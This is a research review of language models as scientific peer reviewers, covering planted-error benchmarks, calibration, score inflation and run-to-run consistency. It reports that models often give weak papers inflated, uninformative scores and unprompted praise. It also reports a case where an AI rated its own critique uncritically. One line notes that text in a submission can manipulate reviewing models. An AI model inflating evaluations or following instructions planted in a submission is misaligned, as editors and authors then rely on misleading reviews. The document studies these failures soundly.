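Li's second objection is fair for editors who have only skimmed a paper, since they can judge whether a review is clear and thorough but not whether a subtle objection is correct. However, the scientists in the *Nature*-family study were specialists who spent about three hours on each paper, and they still preferred GPT-5.2's criticisms on the combined measure.

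His broader complaint is that no study has tested machine-written reviews in a normal review cycle, in which authors must answer every point. King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. GPT-5 raised a median of 36 points in the reviews that Fichtl and colleagues collected. If one in seven were wrong, roughly GPT-5.2's rate in the *Nature*-family study, authors would have to rebut about five false objections.

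*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that today's systems should not write reviews at all. It answers the objection that human reviewers are also biased by saying that human errors differ from person to person and partly cancel out, while models share the same errors. The overlap figures support this argument against using a panel of models, but much less against replacing one human reviewer with one model, because a model repeats a human's criticisms barely more often than another human does.

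### Journal comparisons that disagree

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok (2026) compared ChatGPT's reports with those of human reviewers on 119 articles from *BMJ Open* and found that the humans raised more detailed and more varied points. They conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and awareness of context.

*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half of them accepted and half rejected. Two editors who did not know which reviews were machine-written rated the models' reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

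Authors were less enthusiastic in a survey by Lemberger and colleagues (2026), *How do authors want to use AI for review?* They had received human reviews through Review Commons, a preprint review service, and an AI review from the platform qed. They rated the human reviews better on everything except clarity and politeness. Two of the survey's authors founded qed and another manages Review Commons, so the team had an interest in both kinds of review.

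| Study | Reviewing model | Basis of the judgement | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Ratings by subject experts | Best and worst reviewer of each paper | Best human more often correct, GPT-5.2 ahead on all criteria combined |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5, with former editors for a sample | Paid reviewers | Machine better |
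| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Ratings by two editors | Journal reviewers | Machine better on five of seven criteria |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | ChatGPT | Detail and variety of the points raised | Journal reviewers | Human better |
| Lemberger and colleagues | qed 1.0 | Ratings by the papers' authors | Usually three reviewers combined | Human better except on clarity and politeness |

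Part of the disagreement comes from how many human reviewers the machine was compared with. Lemberger and colleagues compared one machine-written review with the combined comments of about three people. Human reviewers rarely repeat one another, so three of them cover far more than one does, which made the survey a much harder test for the machine than a comparison with a single reviewer.

The choice of judge probably matters too. Editors and the model judge favoured the machine-written reviews, while the authors in the Review Commons survey favoured the human ones. Authors know their papers best, but as Li concedes, they may prefer the review that requires less work from them. But AAAI's survey respondents, who included authors, mostly favoured the machine-written reviews.

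Differences between models can be large. With the same prompt and papers, GPT-5.2 scored 10 points higher than Gemini 3.0 Pro on the combined measure. The effect of the prompt is harder to isolate because the studies that used different prompts also used different models. King and Worthington's two conditions come closest to isolating it, but the second added web search as well as changing the prompt.

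Field also has an effect, on human as well as machine reviews. Fichtl and colleagues measured the share of human reviewers' concerns about a paper that another review also raised. GPT-5's share fell from 52% at ICLR to 33% at *Nature Communications*, and the share for human reviewers, each compared with the others on the same paper, fell from 27% to 14%. GPT-5's higher share came mostly from the length of its reviews, and was comparable to a human reviewer's when the researchers controlled for length. These figures measure agreement rather than correctness, so they can't show whether machine criticisms are more often wrong in some fields. Field alone can't explain the conflict between the *BMJ Open* and cardiology results, since both come from medicine. Those two studies also measured different things. One measured the detail and variety of the points, and the other measured editors' ratings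 of quality.

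## Errors the review misses and questions the paper cannot answer

Suppose a machine-written review criticizes LeafSort for reaching only 74.6% accuracy on Coast and for covering just one dataset in its ablation. Both criticisms are true, and a program could match each to a passage in the paper. But an editor who relied on this review would not learn that the abstract overstates the results.

Strict evidence rules can make this kind of miss more likely. A model that follows "do not infer" literally can report the abstract's claim and the table's results, but it can't add that they conflict.

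### Inference and guesswork

The rule is meant to stop guesses, but the Garden criticism is an inference. If the abstract and the table are taken as printed, the criticism is true regardless of what else the authors did.

"The authors ran each method once and reported a lucky result" is a guess, because the table gives one number per method and the paper does not state the number of runs. The authors may have averaged ten runs and forgotten to mention it, which would make the guess false even though every sentence in the paper is accurate. The reviewer can make the narrower criticism that the authors should report how many runs they did.

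Some inferences also need a premise from outside the paper, and that premise can be wrong. GPT-5.2's objection to the particle physics paper failed because it relied on the premise that authors in that field publish their fitting models. A better rule than "do not infer" would require the model to quote each passage it relies on, state the inference that connects them, and mark any premise from outside the paper.

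### Planting errors in published papers

To measure what reviews miss, researchers need papers with known faults. They usually make them:

1. They take a published paper and assume that it is sound.
2. A language model alters one or more passages so that the paper contains a specific error.
3. The reviewing system reviews the altered paper.
4. A judge, usually another model, decides whether the review identifies the injected error.

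The share of errors found measures recall on one known fault per paper. It does not count false criticisms, so a system that objected to every sentence would score well. A review gets no credit for finding a real fault the authors made themselves. The judge can also wrongly count a generic complaint as finding the known fault. Errors written by a model may not resemble the errors scientists make.

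Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, altered 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. They treated a paper's reasoning as a chain, in which results support conclusions and conclusions support a finding, and had GPT-4o-mini break the chain in three ways:

- **Finding edits** distort what the paper claims to have shown. One paper had reported that its method beat text-only systems and earlier speech models, and the altered version claimed that it beat all existing models. Other edits reverse cause and effect or drop a condition.
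- **Conclusion edits** add a result that the experiments never produced, such as a 7% gain alongside the 5% gain that the authors measured.
- **Result edits** weaken or negate a result so that it no longer supports the conclusion. In one table, a score of 0.907 became 0.807.

Human checkers judged that about 90% of a sample of the edits really did damage the paper's soundness.

Dycke and Gurevych did not count how many errors the reviews mentioned. They measured whether the reviews changed, using the number of comments related to soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. As a control, they also made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling. For each measure they calculated

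*z* = |*F* − *H*| / *s*

where *F* is the average change in the reviews after a faulty edit, *H* is the average change after a harmless one, and *s* is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. A simulated reviewer that always mentioned the error and lowered its score averaged 1.70 across the three measures. The best of twelve real systems averaged 0.13, and none reacted significantly more to the errors than to the harmless edits.

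Noise explains part of this result. Reviews of the same paper before and after a harmless edit shared only 27% to 57% of their points, depending on the system, so a small change in response to a real error would be hard to detect. An average can also hide individual reviews that did mention the error. The systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

### How many errors the systems found

Fang and colleagues took 115 of the same papers, each in three versions altered to contain an error, and used GPT-5.4 nano to judge whether any weakness listed in a review identified the error. ProReviewer, which reads a paper in steps and keeps an evidence log, caught 27% of the errors. The best rival, AI Scientist-v2, caught 21% with a model about 50 times larger.

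The six-point gap is about 21 altered papers, which chance might explain. Almost all of it came from edits to findings, where ProReviewer caught 24% and AI Scientist-v2 caught 9%. Both caught 27% of edits to conclusions. Two systems trained to imitate human reviews or reviewing steps caught 5% or less overall.

AAAI's reviewing system did much better on a different test. Biswas and colleagues made SPECS, a set of 783 altered versions of 120 AAAI 2025 papers, with five kinds of error that correspond to the system's five reviewing stages. The system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The last column shows how many errors in a small sample were considered valid, and worth pointing out in a review, by both human checkers.

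| Kind of error | Altered papers | Single prompt | AAAI-26 system | Valid in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The checkers agreed that nine of the 35 sampled errors were too minor to mention, and they disagreed about four others. A good reviewer might leave such errors out, so a perfect score on SPECS would not be desirable. Both approaches were tested on the same altered papers, so the comparison still shows that examining a paper one aspect at a time, with code and web search available, catches more errors than asking for a whole review at once.

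The errors in *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) are deliberately hard to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 planted errors in papers from ICML 2025, each undermining a main claim. The researchers then told a fresh copy of the same model that the paper contained an error, asked it to find the error, and discarded those it found. After this and other filters, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained.

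The final set has 713 altered papers. Five models received each PDF and had to list up to ten passages with errors, the most serious first, without writing a review. GPT-5 did best, listing the right passage for 39.1% of the papers but ranking it first for only 9.0%.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) graded errors by how much they matter. Its benchmark, from the company Sakana AI, contains 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 conference papers. A model mapped each paper's claims, evidence and methods as a network so that the researchers could place contradictions at different distances from a main claim. Their review system reads the main text three times, first to outline it, then to take detailed and critical notes, and finally to write the review.

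The system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next-best system, and it generally found fewer as the distance grew. Some of its lead came from the underlying model. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4 while its rivals ran on OpenAI models, and a rival that switched to Claude Sonnet 4 improved considerably but still found fewer contradictions.

The system did far worse on real mistakes. Teo and colleagues also ran it on papers that authors had withdrawn after discovering an error, and compared its reviews with the withdrawal notes. It identified the exact problem in 16% of the papers and raised a similar one in 26%. In one case that counted only as similar, the withdrawal note cited a flaw in Lemma 9, and the system wrote that the authors had not convincingly established the lemma's correctness. It is debatable whether the system had found the flaw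 or merely doubted a complicated proof.

The planted contradictions may be easier to notice because they disrupt the surrounding text. Human raters found that 34% of a sample did not flow naturally from the neighbouring sentences. But artificial wording isn't the only cause of the gap, because the system was built for machine learning papers and most of the withdrawn papers came from mathematics and physics.

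### Why the rates are not comparable

| Test | Altered papers | What the system had to produce | What counted as a find | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 345 | A review | The judge was highly confident that a weakness identified the error | 27% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 | A review | The review identified the error, and the judge could cite an excerpt | 64% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 | Up to ten suspect passages | One passage matched the error | 39% |
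| Teo and colleagues | 1,164 | Four reviews | At least one review identified the contradiction | Over 70% for main claims |

The number of attempts alone could account for large differences. If one review finds an error 27% of the time, at least one of four independent reviews will find it 72% of the time (1 − 0.73⁴). Reviews from one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but ProReviewer's 27% and the Sakana figure may still be closer than they look.

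The errors differ just as much in difficulty. Xi and colleagues kept only errors that a strong model had missed, while the AAAI team did not filter out the easy ones. The AAAI system also ran on GPT-5, which is far stronger than the small model behind ProReviewer. Comparing the systems would require running them on the same altered papers with the same judge. It would also require running them on the originals, to see how often each system reports the inserted error when it isn't there.

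### Findings that never reach the review

A system can find a flaw and still leave it out of its review. Fang and colleagues examined 50 conclusion edits that ProReviewer's reviews had missed, and in 44% of them the evidence log recorded the inconsistency. In one case, ProReviewer marked a claim as weak in the log because the conclusion overstated the results, but its review listed only missing baselines and limited ablations. If the sample is representative, reporting every inconsistency recorded in the log would have raised detection of conclusion edits from 27% to about 59%.

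The other misses happened at an earlier step. For about half of the result edits it missed, ProReviewer had accepted the text's claim of an improvement without comparing the changed number with the relevant table or figure. Among the edits to findings, reversed causes were the hardest to catch, because "A causes B" and "B causes A" can sound equally plausible, and only the design of the experiment shows which one it tested.

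AAAI's system also lost findings, as its final review mentioned fewer significance errors than the dedicated stage caught. For the other four kinds of error, the final review did at least as well as the dedicated stage, probably because other stages caught some of the same errors. The self-critique may explain the exception, because it only rereads the paper and a criticism based on outside literature could be judged unsupported, but the organisers did not test this.

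A program could show the editor every serious log entry that the review leaves out. This would recover some true findings with little effort, but some of the entries would be misreadings of the paper.

### Caution against detection

Precision and recall pull against each other, and researchers often combine them in the F1 score:

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The LeafSort review that makes only the Garden criticism has an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 40%, and the one with three correct criticisms among ten has 43%. The scores are nearly equal, but the short review misses three faults and the long one makes seven false objections. Which is worse depends on whether the review will inform a rejection or help authors revise a draft.

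The ICML test shows the same tension. GPT-5 usually listed nine suspect passages and found 39.1% of the errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro usually listed four and found 19.8%. Xi and colleagues did not check how many of the other listed passages contained real faults.

Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, measured the trade-off most directly, by changing what they rewarded a model for. They did not plant errors. They collected about 23,000 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions, written by humans and by GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5.4 decide which were both sound, meaning that they rest on correct premises, and substantive, meaning that they threaten a main claim. These formed the reference list. The researchers then trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to write criticisms of its own. The full reward combined soundness, substance and coverage of the reference list, and the other versions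 each left out one part:

| What the reward included | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness, substance and coverage | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Soundness and substance | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Substance and coverage | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Soundness and coverage | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

(The F1 scores are averages over papers, so they don't follow exactly from the other two columns.)

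Without a reward for coverage, the model became precise but found almost no faults, which shows the danger of judging a reviewer only by how few false statements it makes. Adding the soundness reward to the other two more than tripled precision and lowered recall only slightly, from 53.0 to 51.4. So checking that criticisms are true need not make a reviewer miss many more faults, as long as it is also rewarded for finding them.

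The exact figures depend on the model that does the grading. Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, at 73.8, when GPT-5.4 graded the criticisms, but only 54.2 when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Ryu and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference list is incomplete, so a criticism that matches nothing on it may still be good. On a sample of 226 criticisms, GPT-5.4's labels agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but that agreement was only moderate.

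### What the paper alone cannot settle

All of these planted errors leave some trace in the paper, such as a number that no longer matches a claim. But a reviewer cannot tell from the paper alone whether the contribution is new or which related work is missing. The paper also cannot settle whether the results are reproducible, because a results table can be consistent with the rest of the paper even if nobody else could obtain the same numbers.

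Two of the systems above avoid these questions. ProReviewer reads only the manuscript, and Ryu and colleagues excluded criticisms that depend on outside citations. This makes their tests cleaner but leaves out part of a reviewer's job.

GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, and AAAI's reviewing ran from August to November 2025, so the model could know about nearly a year of recent research only through web search or the submission itself. The instruction to ignore preprints kept out unreviewed work, but it probably also excluded some of the closest competing work, because researchers in the field often post papers months before a conference publishes them.

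Search also introduces new kinds of error. Fang and colleagues built a prototype novelty checker for ProReviewer. The checker turns a claim into keyword searches, retrieves the titles and abstracts of papers posted before the submission date, and returns a short list of related works with a verdict of novel, partial overlap or known.

The demonstration uses Surf3R, a method for reconstructing 3D surfaces from photographs. ProReviewer had logged the claim that Surf3R is the first method of its kind for surface reconstruction without known camera positions. The checker found Splatt3R, which also works without camera positions but produces new views of a scene rather than accurate surfaces, and returned "partial overlap". The review then called the claim overstated and told the authors to specify that the novelty lies in surface reconstruction. But the logged claim was already limited to surface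 reconstruction. The search result was relevant, but the review compared it with a broader claim than the one in the log.

A literature search can also give the model information that a reviewer should not have. Teo and colleagues switched off their literature agent for the withdrawn papers because the model might have found the withdrawal notes online. In ordinary reviewing, the model could find the authors' names or, for an older paper, the published version.

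Running a paper's code can test whether its results reproduce, but failures are hard to interpret. FactReview got usable evidence from the code of fewer than a third of the papers it tried. A crash may come from a missing file or an outdated library, and a short run on a small dataset is weak evidence about a full experiment. When a model instead writes a snippet to test an equation, as AAAI's system could, a wrong result may come from the model misreading the method.

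Text inside a submission can also influence the model reading it, and Teo and colleagues confirmed that automated review systems remain vulnerable to this.

### How well models judge novelty

The evidence on novelty is thinner than the evidence on errors, and most of it is unfavourable. Weak judgement of novelty and significance was the main complaint in AAAI's survey even though the system could search the web, so access to the literature was not enough. One author who otherwise praised the review said that human insight "remains indispensable" for evaluating novelty. The system in SPECS also found fewer errors about significance than any other kind, but this is weak evidence because both checkers accepted only three of the seven significance errors they sampled.

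Models also write about novelty less often than people do. Teo and colleagues used o3-mini to label the subject of each strength and weakness in human and machine-written reviews. When criticising a paper, human reviewers put more emphasis on clarity and novelty, while the Sakana system and GPT-5.1 put more on whether the work was valid.

The gap between a model's mix of topics and the human one varies by model. On a scale where 0 means identical, GPT-5.1 scored 0.491 for the qualities that weaknesses addressed, such as novelty, validity and clarity, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 0.09. Some models therefore come close to the human balance with a simple prompt.

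A model can mention novelty as often as human reviewers do and still misjudge it. A direct test would have models review submissions whose main idea experts later found in an earlier paper, along with similar submissions that were new. The models could search only literature available when each paper was submitted, and researchers would count the duplicates the models missed and the original papers they wrongly called derivative.

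## Confidence, tone and scores

People who call a machine-written review overconfident may mean that it reports a confidence higher than the model's accuracy, that it makes weak points in assertive language, or that its score for the paper is too high or too precise. A review can have one of these faults without the others. For example, "The authors tuned the method on the test images" sounds certain even if the review reports a confidence of 3 out of 10. A model that rates every paper two points too high may still rank them correctly.

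### Calibration in ten criticisms

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred criticisms, about 80 of them should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the statements into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

*ECE* = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

The sum runs over the groups. *n* is the number of statements in a group, *N* is the total number of statements, *a* is the share of the group's statements that are correct, and *c* is the group's average stated confidence.

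Suppose a model makes ten criticisms of LeafSort and gives each a confidence of either 90% or 60%.

| Stated confidence | Criticisms | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20 points |

Each group holds half the criticisms, so the error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25, or 25 points. Most of this error doesn't show in the overall averages, since the model's mean confidence is 75% and 70% of its criticisms are correct. If the two false criticisms in the top group are those about tuning and ablation, and the Garden criticism is in the bottom group, an editor who reads only the confident half sees two false objections and misses the overstated abstract.

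To be useful, confidence scores must have a low calibration error and also be higher for correct criticisms than for false ones. If the model had stated 70% for all ten criticisms, its calibration error would be zero, but the number would not help anyone decide which criticisms to check.

Ten criticisms are far too few to measure accuracy reliably, because changing one verdict moves a group's accuracy by 20 points. The verdicts are also uncertain, since experts who rated real criticisms often disagreed about which were wrong.

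### Stated confidence that barely varies

Akella and colleagues tested stated confidence for overall ratings, not for individual criticisms. They collected 28,033 papers with 77,845 human reviews and had nine open models write reviews and give a rating and a confidence score, each from 1 to 10. They compared each rating with the median human rating and counted a difference of up to one point as acceptable, because human reviewers typically differ by 1 to 1.5 points.

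Almost all the models' confidence values lay between 7 and 10, whether the rating was within a point of the human median or eight points above it, so confidence gave little indication of how far off a rating was. Models that produce reasoning before answering did no better.

More information made the models more confident but hardly more accurate. Five of them also rated the papers' ideas from the title, abstract and keywords alone, with confidence values ranging from about 5 to 10. With the full text, the average error of these five fell only from 3.05 to 2.99 points, and Llama 3.3's error rose from 2.84 to 3.38. The comparison is loose because rating an idea and rating a whole paper are different tasks.

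Akella and colleagues contrast this with human reviewers, whose confidence varied more and was lower for very high and very low ratings. They did not test whether the confident reviewers were more accurate or compute a calibration error, and the human median is only a rough stand-in for a paper's true quality. Still, errors of several points in the same direction are hard to attribute to the human scores.

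As Akella and colleagues point out, a model's stated confidence is also a number it has learned to produce when asked, and that number may follow habits of wording. It is not a reading of the model's internal probabilities. They also measured how predictable the review text was to the model that wrote it. GPT-OSS-120B had a median perplexity of 1.24, where 1 means that every next piece of a word was certain. The text was very predictable to the model, but that has little to do with whether the rating was right.

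### Generous scores for weak papers

The nine models' average ratings ranged from 7.6 to 9.0. On papers that humans rated 3 or lower, the models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on average, compared with 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers that humans rated 7 or higher. A program that gave every paper an 8 would show the same pattern, so the smaller errors don't show that the models judge good papers better than weak ones. The models' ratings also correlated only weakly with human ratings (below 0.16).

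Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tried to prevent score inflation in GPT-5-mini's reviews of 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. For each possible rating, they gave the model a reference paper that had received that rating from all its human reviewers, and told it to assign the rating only if the new paper was better than the reference.

The model's ratings averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for the human reviewers. At ICLR, papers with a human average of 3.5 got 2.48 points more from the model, while papers with a human average of 7.5 got 0.34 points less. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because the model never gave a 10 and the next rating down on ICLR's scale was 8.

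Zhu and colleagues also report that 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers scored high enough for acceptance. This overstates the model's score inflation. Their cut-off was 5, the score that about 95% of accepted papers reached, but a 5 on ICLR's scale means just below the acceptance threshold. Only about 18% of the model's ICLR ratings, roughly 180 papers, were 5 or lower. Even if all of those were rejected papers, the model gave about 320 of the 500 rejected papers (64%) a 6 or higher, so the inflation is large with either cut-off.

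Rewording the instructions changed the scores greatly. The table shows the share of ICLR papers that received each rating under each of the three wordings.

| Instructions | Rated 3 | Rated 5 | Rated 6 | Rated 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% |
| Without reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% |
| Told to be a very critical reviewer | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% |

The strict instruction removed most of the 8s, but it mainly shifted the cluster of scores to 6. A lower average looks better calibrated but doesn't separate good papers from bad ones. Akella and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told models that only 5% of papers deserve an 8 or more. The average error of a second model, Qwen3-Next, fell from 2.78 to 1.85 points, but its ratings stayed bunched together.

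### Generous, harsh and uninformative scores

A generous score can still be informative. Fichtl and colleagues compared scores for 50 ICLR 2026 submissions, 21 accepted and 29 rejected:

| Reviewer | Average, accepted papers | Average, rejected papers | Correlation with average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.18 | 3.65 | |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.13 |
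| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.01 |

An editor could get some useful information from GPT-5's scores by subtracting about two and a half points. This kind of correction would not help with Llama's scores, which were slightly higher for rejected papers than for accepted ones.

Not all models are generous. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles published in 2026 in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 75.6% recommended major revision or rejection, although the papers had already passed editorial review. The rate ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. Recommending major revision for every paper is as uninformative to an editor as rating every paper 8. The models were harsh overall but did not detect flaws reliably. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each paper, the models found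 between 17.0% and 60.5% of them.

Asking a model for a percentile may help more than asking it for stricter ratings. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) measured how well scores separate accepted from rejected ICLR 2026 papers, using the probability that a random accepted paper scores higher than a random rejected one. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.49 and 0.51, about what guessing would give (0.5). Percentiles from the same models reached 0.66 and 0.72. The models could evidently tell the papers apart to some degree, but their ratings did not reflect this.

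Researchers can also use past decisions to correct the scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a score into a probability, to three models' scores for 504 ICLR 2026 papers. The researchers fitted the curve on four fifths of the papers and tested it on the remaining fifth, holding out each fifth in turn. For all three models, the resulting acceptance probabilities were better than a constant guess. This method calibrates predictions of conference decisions, but it doesn't show whether a particular criticism is correct.

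### Praise in the text

Fichtl and colleagues also counted reviews with phrases such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" and "significant contribution". Such phrases appeared in 47 of Llama's 50 ICLR reviews, 21 of Qwen's, 16 of GPT-5's and 44 of the 192 human reviews. Llama often ended by recommending publication although the prompt did not ask for a decision. The reviews of *Nature Communications* papers showed a similar pattern.

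Review length explains little of the difference between models, because GPT-5 wrote almost twice as much as Llama but used such phrases a third as often. Length could explain why GPT-5 (32%) used them more than human reviewers (23%), whose reviews were less than a seventh as long. A phrase count can also be misleading if it includes negated phrases, such as "not a significant contribution".

The evidence rule that all three models shared did not restrain Llama's praise, and probably could not have, since "suitable for publication" is a value judgement.

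These counts cover praise, but a false criticism in a confident tone is more likely to harm an author. The rule that turns unsupported points into questions can soften that tone. Nobody seems to have measured whether a model's most firmly worded criticisms are correct more often than its hedged ones.

### Ten reviews of the same paper

A score is too precise if a second attempt would often produce a different one. In *56.5% Score Drift*, Voss (2026) reports on a University of Auckland study by Zongrui Yang and colleagues. They had models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, the scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers.

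Voss thinks that a reviewer whose score for a paper moves from 6 to 7 within a week is failing at the core of the job. That seems too severe, because giving ten identical scores in a row is hard. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time on every paper would pass this test for only about 57% of them (0.945¹⁰). Human reviewers also disagree with each other a great deal. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* reports a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two, among 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027.

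Consistent ratings are not necessarily accurate. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six automated reviewers on 150 papers. Jev, one of the two most consistent, changed its rating between two reviews of the same paper only about 5% of the time. It was also the most generous, with an average rating of 8.43, and rated 99% of the papers at least a weak accept. For comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions.

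The difference is easy to see in a formula. If *b* is the distance between a model's average score for a paper and the right score, *s* is the standard deviation of its scores from run to run, and an editor averages *k* independent runs, the expected squared error is

*b*² + *s*² / *k*

Averaging repeated scores reduces their random variation but not their bias. *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (2024) averaged 30 ChatGPT scores for each paper from ICLR 2017, and the mean score was still 8.04, compared with 5.66 for the human reviewers. With a bias *b* of about 2.4 and, say, a standard deviation *s* of 0.5 between runs, going from one run to thirty lowers the squared error only from 6.0 to 5.8.

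Using different models instead of repeated runs has limited benefit because the models share errors. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared panels of up to eight models with human reviewers on 1,404 conference submissions. A single model's scores agreed with human scores about as well as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. The shared errors persisted through simulated rebuttal, discussion and decision. Mueller tried six remedies, including more diverse models and instructions against conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Agreement among eight models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent reviewers.

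### Whether evidence rules improve calibration

No study seems to have asked a model for its confidence in each criticism with and without an evidence rule, so the effect on calibration is unknown. A rule could help if searching for evidence made the model drop the criticisms it could not support or report less confidence in them. It could also do harm by raising the model's confidence more than its accuracy. The results of Akella and colleagues point slightly towards harm, since models given the full paper reported more confidence but were not much more accurate.

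A citation is also a poor signal of confidence if almost every statement has one. In the medical test of quotations, Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to almost every claim, but most of the claims lacked full support. Seeing a quotation therefore gave readers almost no information about which claims to trust. They would learn more from a separate check, because its result differs from claim to claim.

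Asking the model to assess its own work may not provide that signal. In a small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI shown its own critique of a paper gave a rating of 8 and found no problems with the critique, though it flagged several problems in critiques by human reviewers.

A journal could get a more reliable confidence number from a model's past accuracy than from the model's own estimate. Experts could check a few hundred of its past criticisms and sort them by kind, such as contradictions between two passages or claims that something is missing. If 60% of the claims that something is missing had proved correct, the journal would print "60%" beside the next such claim, regardless of the model's stated confidence. The journal would need to update these figures for every new model and prompt.

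### How reviewers and editors treat cited criticisms

A quotation could make a wrong criticism easier to catch or easier to believe. Suppose a reviewer reads the tuning criticism with "We report accuracy on the test images" attached. If the reviewer looks up that sentence in the paper, they will probably find the one about validation images nearby and see that the criticism is wrong. If they take the quotation as proof that someone has already checked, the false criticism goes into the final review with a quotation that seems to support it.

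Chen and colleagues note that research on automation has found that some people lean too heavily on a machine's suggestions while others reject accurate ones. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studies of data annotation and programming show that people's own output changes after they see an AI's. The paper lists as an open question whether reviewers catch the AI's errors or pass them on.

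There is little evidence from peer review itself. In the same small study, four people used the same AI critique to rate one ICLR 2025 paper and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the four raters, which would explain the narrower spread, but four ratings of one paper prove very little. The original scores also date from after the authors' rebuttal, which the four raters did not have.

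In the far larger randomised experiment at ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues report that allowing reviewers limited help from a language model had near-zero effects on paper scores, final decisions and the reviewers' confidence, although reviews became 5.5% to 7% longer. But the policy did not allow reviewers to ask a model for strengths and weaknesses, and many reviewers in both groups broke the rules. The experiment therefore can't show how reading a list of machine-written criticisms affects a reviewer. The NeurIPS trial comes closer because it compares unassisted reviewing with two kinds of access to a model, but those two differ in the guidance that reviewers get, not in whether the model cites evidence.

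None of these studies compared how people treat the same machine-written criticism with and without a citation, a test that would need both true and false criticisms. If quotations raised acceptance of the Garden and tuning criticisms by the same amount, they would be making criticisms more persuasive without helping reviewers judge whether they were true. Quotations would be helping if reviewers accepted more of the true criticisms and fewer of the false ones. Recording whether reviewers opened the cited passage would show whether the effect came from checking the evidence or from trusting the citation without checking it.

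Until someone runs that experiment, it seems sensible to follow Fichtl and colleagues, who recommend that reviewers form their own assessment before they see any machine-written feedback. This protects the first judgement from anchoring, but reviewers still have to decide whether a quoted objection is right, usually with less time and patience than they had for the first reading.
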